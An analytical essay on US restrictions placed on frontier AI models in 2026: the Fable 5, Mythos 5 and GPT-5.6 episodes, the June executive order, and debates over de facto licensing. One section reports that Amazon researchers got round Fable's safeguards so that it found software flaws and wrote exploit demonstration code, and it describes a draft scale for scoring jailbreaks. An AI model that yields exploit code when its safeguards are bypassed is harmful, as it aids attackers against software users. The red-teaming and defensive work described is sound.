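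## What happened to their case when Washington began restricting models in 2026?

Trump's unpredictability, which Hammond had seen as a point in the president's favour, soon affected the AI companies. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later his officials told Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its best public model, which in practice meant cutting off everyone. Later that month they asked OpenAI to hold back its next release. Ball and Hammond had long argued that the danger from AI was real and that requiring government permission was the wrong response, so the events of June tested both claims.

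### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and offered it only to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. When Anthropic planned to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

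Officials had no specific legal power to block the expansion. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* accepts that the government had a legitimate interest in such a model, but points out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. It had reason to comply because refusing would have worsened an already poor relationship. Ball called the arrangement "informal, highly improvised" licensing before there was any order.

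Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting AI models as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Trump was due to sign a milder order on 21 May but withdrew it at the last minute. He was reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The draft would have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The order he signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days.

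The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model before the public. The 30-day early-access period comes before release to those partners, so the public might wait longer. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

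Market liberals disagreed about the order from the start. Ball thought it was a small-to-medium mistake. He pointed out that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the order covered the model they were training. He also asked what the intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer. Hammond was glad the order existed and worried less than Ball that testing would turn into licensing, but he wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to run the testing. He suggested that the NSA could keep a private benchmark and let anyone submit a model to it.

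Neil Chilson welcomed the clause against licensing. He also noticed that officials had no firm deadline for deciding whether a model was covered, or for giving their views on who could have it once the 30 days were over. He feared they would use those gaps to favor certain companies. David Sacks thought the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases, and did not believe Trump would allow the scheme to become an FDA for AI.

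### Fable and GPT-5.6

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a few partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both, wherever they lived. Ball said in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution that officials gave about 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

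Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could check them. The company also complained, in a statement carried by the British broadcaster LBC, that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

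The government's reasons remained unclear. A week after the order, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* left open whether officials were acting on national security concerns, dislike of Anthropic or both. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the official explanation kept changing, and that officials eventually cited the access Anthropic had given to SK Telecom, a Korean company. He saw no obvious threat in this and thought such a model should be used to protect an allied telephone network.

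The White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy then asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

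| Model | What officials did | Power they used | How access returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals, 12 June | Export control | Some American organisations, 26 June |
| Fable 5 | Barred foreign nationals, 12 June | Export control | Users worldwide, 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for release to approved partners only, late June | None; a request | Public release, 9 July |

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming work. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing,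 and computing power. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce. The White House cleared GPT-5.6 after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to Holmberg (2026) in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

### Was it licensing?

Ball published *What Should Be Done* on 26 June, when Fable was still unavailable. He argued that the "voluntary" testing programme had always been an involuntary licensing regime, and that events had now proved it. He predicted that until somebody wrote a safety standard, the government would refuse every laboratory's request to release a model this capable to the public. Three days later, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) also called the new arrangement licensing.

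CSIS analysts had read the same order very differently a few weeks earlier, before officials acted against Fable. They thought it showed that accelerationists were still in charge. They expected little to change in practice, because sharing models was voluntary and most leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test theirs before release. They also took the cancelled ceremony and the cut from 90 days to 30 as evidence of how much influence technology executives had over the White House.

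Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) falls between the two. Its author, who works for one of the people who had proposed an FDA for AI, argues that the order created most of what a mandatory system would need, especially a government benchmark, but left companies free to stay out. A voluntary scheme reaches the laboratories that already cooperate but does nothing about one that is reckless or changes its mind. The author considers hacking a good place to start because testers can check fairly objectively whether a flaw exists and the model exploits it.

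CSIS read the order's text correctly but misjudged what would follow, because its analysts assumed that officials would restrict models only through the order. The testing scheme did not yet exist, and officials instead used the Commerce Department's existing export powers and requests from White House offices. The disclaimer in section 3(c) was accurate, but it limits only what section 3 itself authorises, so it protected nobody from these other measures.

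This also qualifies Ball's account. The order didn't create the licensing he described, and officials might well have done the same without it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues this in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, calling the order a symptom of the situation rather than its cause. Ball's prediction was also too gloomy. Fable returned five days after he published the essay, and GPT-5.6 reached the public eight days after that, although nobody had published a standard.

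Ball's main complaint, that nobody knew the requirements, held up much better. In early August the White House invited several companies to review its draft testing framework, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that it had no plans to make the framework public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology. The invited companies might by then have known what officials wanted, but start-ups that were not invited still had no way to know, and the public could not tell whether the tests were any good.

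The secrecy helps explain how a voluntary scheme becomes hard to refuse. Reddy (2026) notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that because the benchmark is classified, a company can learn whether its model is covered only by taking part. Taking part also gives it a say in who gets early access, which is commercially valuable. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that stays out also has to wonder what officials will do next.

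The Fable episode also exposes a difficulty with Just Security's simple test. The flaws in Amazon's report existed and the model found them, but so did cheaper models already on sale. A useful benchmark would have to measure how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale for judging "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The draft scores a technique on four points:

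- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

On the first point, the Amazon technique would score close to zero if Anthropic's tests are right. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that companies could learn to game whatever benchmark the government adopts. That is a reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the passing mark.

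### The cost of holding models back

One of Ball's reasons for ending the restrictions quickly was that frontier models are very expensive to train, and companies recover much of the cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model earns most of its profit in its first 20 weeks, a three-week delay takes away 15 percent of that time. But if the government delays every leading company equally, each one's rivals also arrive later, and much of the loss disappears. The loss is greatest when officials single out one company or when foreign competitors aren't delayed.

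The second possibility worried people in June. Axios reported that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones at cybersecurity in two security evaluations. If so, holding back American models kept little from attackers. Mowshowitz was less worried about competition in general, because he estimated that Chinese models were roughly nine months behind and thought a two-month delay would still leave American models comfortably ahead. He also stressed that the policy slowed the release of models but not their development. This would widen the gap between what a laboratory has and what the public knows about, which is a bad outcome for anyone who, like Ball, worries most about what happens inside the laboratories.

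Ball also worried that the restrictions would hurt the data-centre boom. Investors had funded data centres expecting companies to sell AI to the whole world, and nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve a hundred approved customers. If the global market disappeared, he thought, panic could spread to the owners of power stations and factories who expected business from the AI industry. The restrictions ended too soon to test this.

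His more interesting argument is that companies learn which safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use a model, just as nobody could have designed modern computer security when software was new. He had disliked some of Fable's restrictions, but thought a cautious release would have let Anthropic loosen them as it learned. This argument applies well to safeguards that block too much, because annoyed customers complain, but less well to the rare failure that helps somebody build a weapon, because the harm may outweigh anything the company learns from it.

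Ball worried most about power, because if only a few organisations can use the best models, they will probably be ones that are already rich and powerful, including the federal government. MTS Live's *Leviathan Wakes* recalls that he had warned in May, in his essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*, that a state which understood what these models could do would try to control them more tightly than any earlier digital technology. A month later Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 one customer at a time. Hammond wrote that the country had gone from no AI regulation to "CFIUS-but-for-API-access in about a week", referring to the committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. He had been relaxed about the order at the start of the month, so events had moved him some way towards Ball's position.

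The restrictions also led some people to support a clear law. Ball compared the moment to the early 2020s, when, in his view, raw pressure from the Biden administration led even committed libertarians in the cryptocurrency business to prefer predictable rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Sacks, by contrast, wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to favour innovation, and that the country would abandon that strategy "at our peril".

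### Who was to blame?

Ball said Marc Andreessen blamed the people who saw AI's risks coming for the government's response. Mowshowitz says Andreessen sent him a message saying that Mowshowitz had got what he wanted, then deleted it. Others made a similar charge against Anthropic, including The Algorithmic Bridge, whose *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today* says "Anthropic got what they wanted".

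Ball answered that AI progress, not anyone's rhetoric, had driven the government's actions. He blamed the lack of preparation on officials and outside allies who had spent a year "singing a lullaby" about the risks, and pointed to the November 2025 draft order that dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. He added that most of the people now making decisions had not worked on AI policy a year earlier, so they were not at fault for inheriting bad advice. He also blamed himself for not arguing against that advice more forcefully while he worked in the White House.

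The timing supports Ball's explanation. Safety advocates had been warning officials for about three years, during which Trump revoked Biden's order and threatened the states over their AI laws. The White House began restricting access within weeks of Mythos. A new model explains that sudden change much better than years of warnings do. The Amazon researchers who prompted the action against Fable had also reported a specific technical finding.

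Still, the new capability and the warnings are hard to separate completely. The government learned what Mythos could do largely because Anthropic announced it and withheld the model from the public. If the company had quietly released it, officials might have noticed what it could do later, probably after an attack. That would hardly have led to calmer regulation, so even if Anthropic's candour sped up the response, this is a weak argument for silence.

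Andreessen's better argument is that people who spend years telling the government a technology is dangerous should expect a clumsy response once officials believe them. Mowshowitz answered with a parable about Covid-19, in which the people who warned of a pandemic in January 2020 were not to blame for the badly run lockdowns in March. He is right about blame, but three weeks earlier he had written that people should be happy about the June order compared with having nothing, while admitting that officials could easily abuse it. He now called the new policy "maximally terrible". Advocates can't control what a government does with their advice, and should allow for that when they give it.

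Ball's account also leaves out politics. In his podcast interview that month, he had said that politics undeniably coloured the action against Fable, along with real security concerns and officials' inexperience. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. Its treatment of OpenAI a fortnight later suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation, but OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order with 90 minutes' notice. Progress in AI explains why the government acted, but not why it treated the two companies differently.

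Neglect probably explains some of the confusion. The administration had a plan for expert testing, which Ball had drafted, but CAISI, the office meant to carry it out, was in disarray when Mythos arrived. Before the Commerce Department acted, a few people with access to several models could have checked whether the Amazon technique gave attackers anything new.

### From the accord to California

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January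 2027.

The accord gives Ball much of what he wanted in June, when he told readers that passing a law would take time. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so until January they will have little to check a company against except its own promises, which is how Ball proposed to begin. A company that abandoned its commitments would also break no law. A libertarian might count that as a virtue, but has reason to distrust the word "voluntary" after June. An act of Congress could bind the government as well as the companies.

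Hammond adopted the new vocabulary, and in November he renamed his programme at the Foundation for American Innovation to Super Intelligence Policy. He has a serious reason for treating superintelligence as a separate subject, which is that he thinks it needs new laws and concepts. But the official term blurs the distinction he relies on. Targeted rules for superintelligence are harder to explain if a federal agency uses the same name for a system that improves itself and one that sorts the post.

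California meanwhile moved towards stronger powers. Transformer reported on 20 November 2026 on proposals there for emergency shutdowns and for monitors at the laboratories. The two proposals raise different problems for a market liberal. A monitor resembles the outside experts Ball wants inside the laboratories, provided the monitor reports its findings and does not run the company. An emergency shutdown is the power Washington improvised in June. Writing it into law could be an improvement if the law defines an emergency, sets how long an order lasts and names the court that can overturn it.

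Ball has praised the states' disclosure laws, and in his June interview he called the states laboratories for policy. But that same month he said that developing frontier models is clearly interstate commerce and merits a federal law overriding the states. On that view, one state should not be able to shut down a model that the whole country uses. Hammond's wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws leads to the same objection. That objection would be stronger if Congress had passed its own law.

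### Ball at OpenAI

Ball announced in June that he would join OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the leading laboratories had become a new centre of political and economic power, and compared their rise to the birth of modern finance in the Dutch Republic and Britain. He no longer thought he could understand the laboratories from outside. His team would look six to twelve months ahead and work with technical staff on questions such as how to govern models that a company uses only internally. A separate department does OpenAI's lobbying.

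Ball said he would keep an independent public voice, and OpenAI did not ask to review the interview before publication. *What Should Be Done* opens with a statement that nothing in it is an official or unofficial view of OpenAI. Ball also asks readers to treat the audit proposal as his own and notes that he has not yet started the job. He discloses his affiliation with Fathom too, which matters as much as the OpenAI disclosure because he lists Fathom among the groups from which an auditing industry might grow.

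These disclaimers are useful, but they don't remove a writer's interest in the outcome. By the time Ball wrote that every week of delay was costing the laboratories money, he had agreed to work for a company whose new model was awaiting approval. OpenAI published its own complaint about the process the same day. OpenAI's president is a major backer of Leading the Future, the political committees that oppose strict AI rules.

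Ball made his central proposals before he joined OpenAI. He suggested private auditors in April 2025 and drafted a federal disclosure duty that October, so OpenAI can't have paid him to come up with those ideas. Audits of automated research would also burden his new employer. Ball, Lee and Mowshowitz all called the June restrictions licensing, even though Mowshowitz wants stricter regulation than Ball does.

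Other claims call for more caution. Ball says the laboratories are best placed to write the first safety standards, which may be true but also suits them. In the podcast he accused a rival of his future employer, Anthropic, of harming competition by weakening Fable's output in the name of safety. He was also interested in having the Federal Trade Commission promise not to treat a narrow agreement among laboratories to slow down as a cartel. That might solve a real problem, since competitors are afraid to slow down alone, but it would also let a few large companies coordinate with the government's approval. Ball warned that such a promise would need careful limits.

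The easiest check is to compare what he writes now with his 2025 drafts. His federal bill covered any company that spent at least $1 billion on frontier research, whether or not it sold anything. If he later favoured a weaker duty, readers would want a reason that doesn't depend on confidential information. Working inside a laboratory will teach him things outsiders don't know, and he may be unable to publish the evidence.

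### Build capacity early, or keep it out of government's hands?

People who want a more capable government can point to the Fable dispute. Officials restricted the model based on one report, then lifted the controls after two and a half weeks of technical work involving CAISI's researchers. If that work had come first, the government might have asked for a better classifier and left the model available.

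Libertarians can point to the same weeks as evidence of how little constrained the government. The Commerce Department used its power over exports to take a product away from American customers. The White House then obtained a say over individual customers just by asking. Better tests would have given officials better information, but would not have stopped them from favouring one company or using access as leverage. Ball made this criticism in general terms when he said a government monopoly of frontier AI would endanger civil liberties whoever was president.

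It also matters where the government puts its experts. The June order gives the decisive judgement to the NSA, an intelligence agency whose tests outsiders can't inspect. Ball was alarmed that officials might test models the public doesn't know exist against standards those officials can't disclose. Hammond's civilian alternative would build just as much expertise and keep much less of it secret. He also argued that Europeans may not trust or buy an American model once a spy agency has examined it.

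If officials' ignorance caused the trouble in June, restrictions should become shorter, narrower and more predictable as officials learn. If the power itself is the problem, restrictions should spread to more companies and purposes. The first few cases slightly favour the first explanation. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview, and in July Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model without any reported standoff. But these are only three cases, and over the same weeks official review also spread from one company to most of the industry.

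The standards due in January 2027 will be better evidence. If the government publishes them, a company can learn what officials expect before it spends heavily on training a model. If the government keeps them secret, as it planned to do with the August framework, officials will have gained expertise, but everyone else will still have to guess what they expect.
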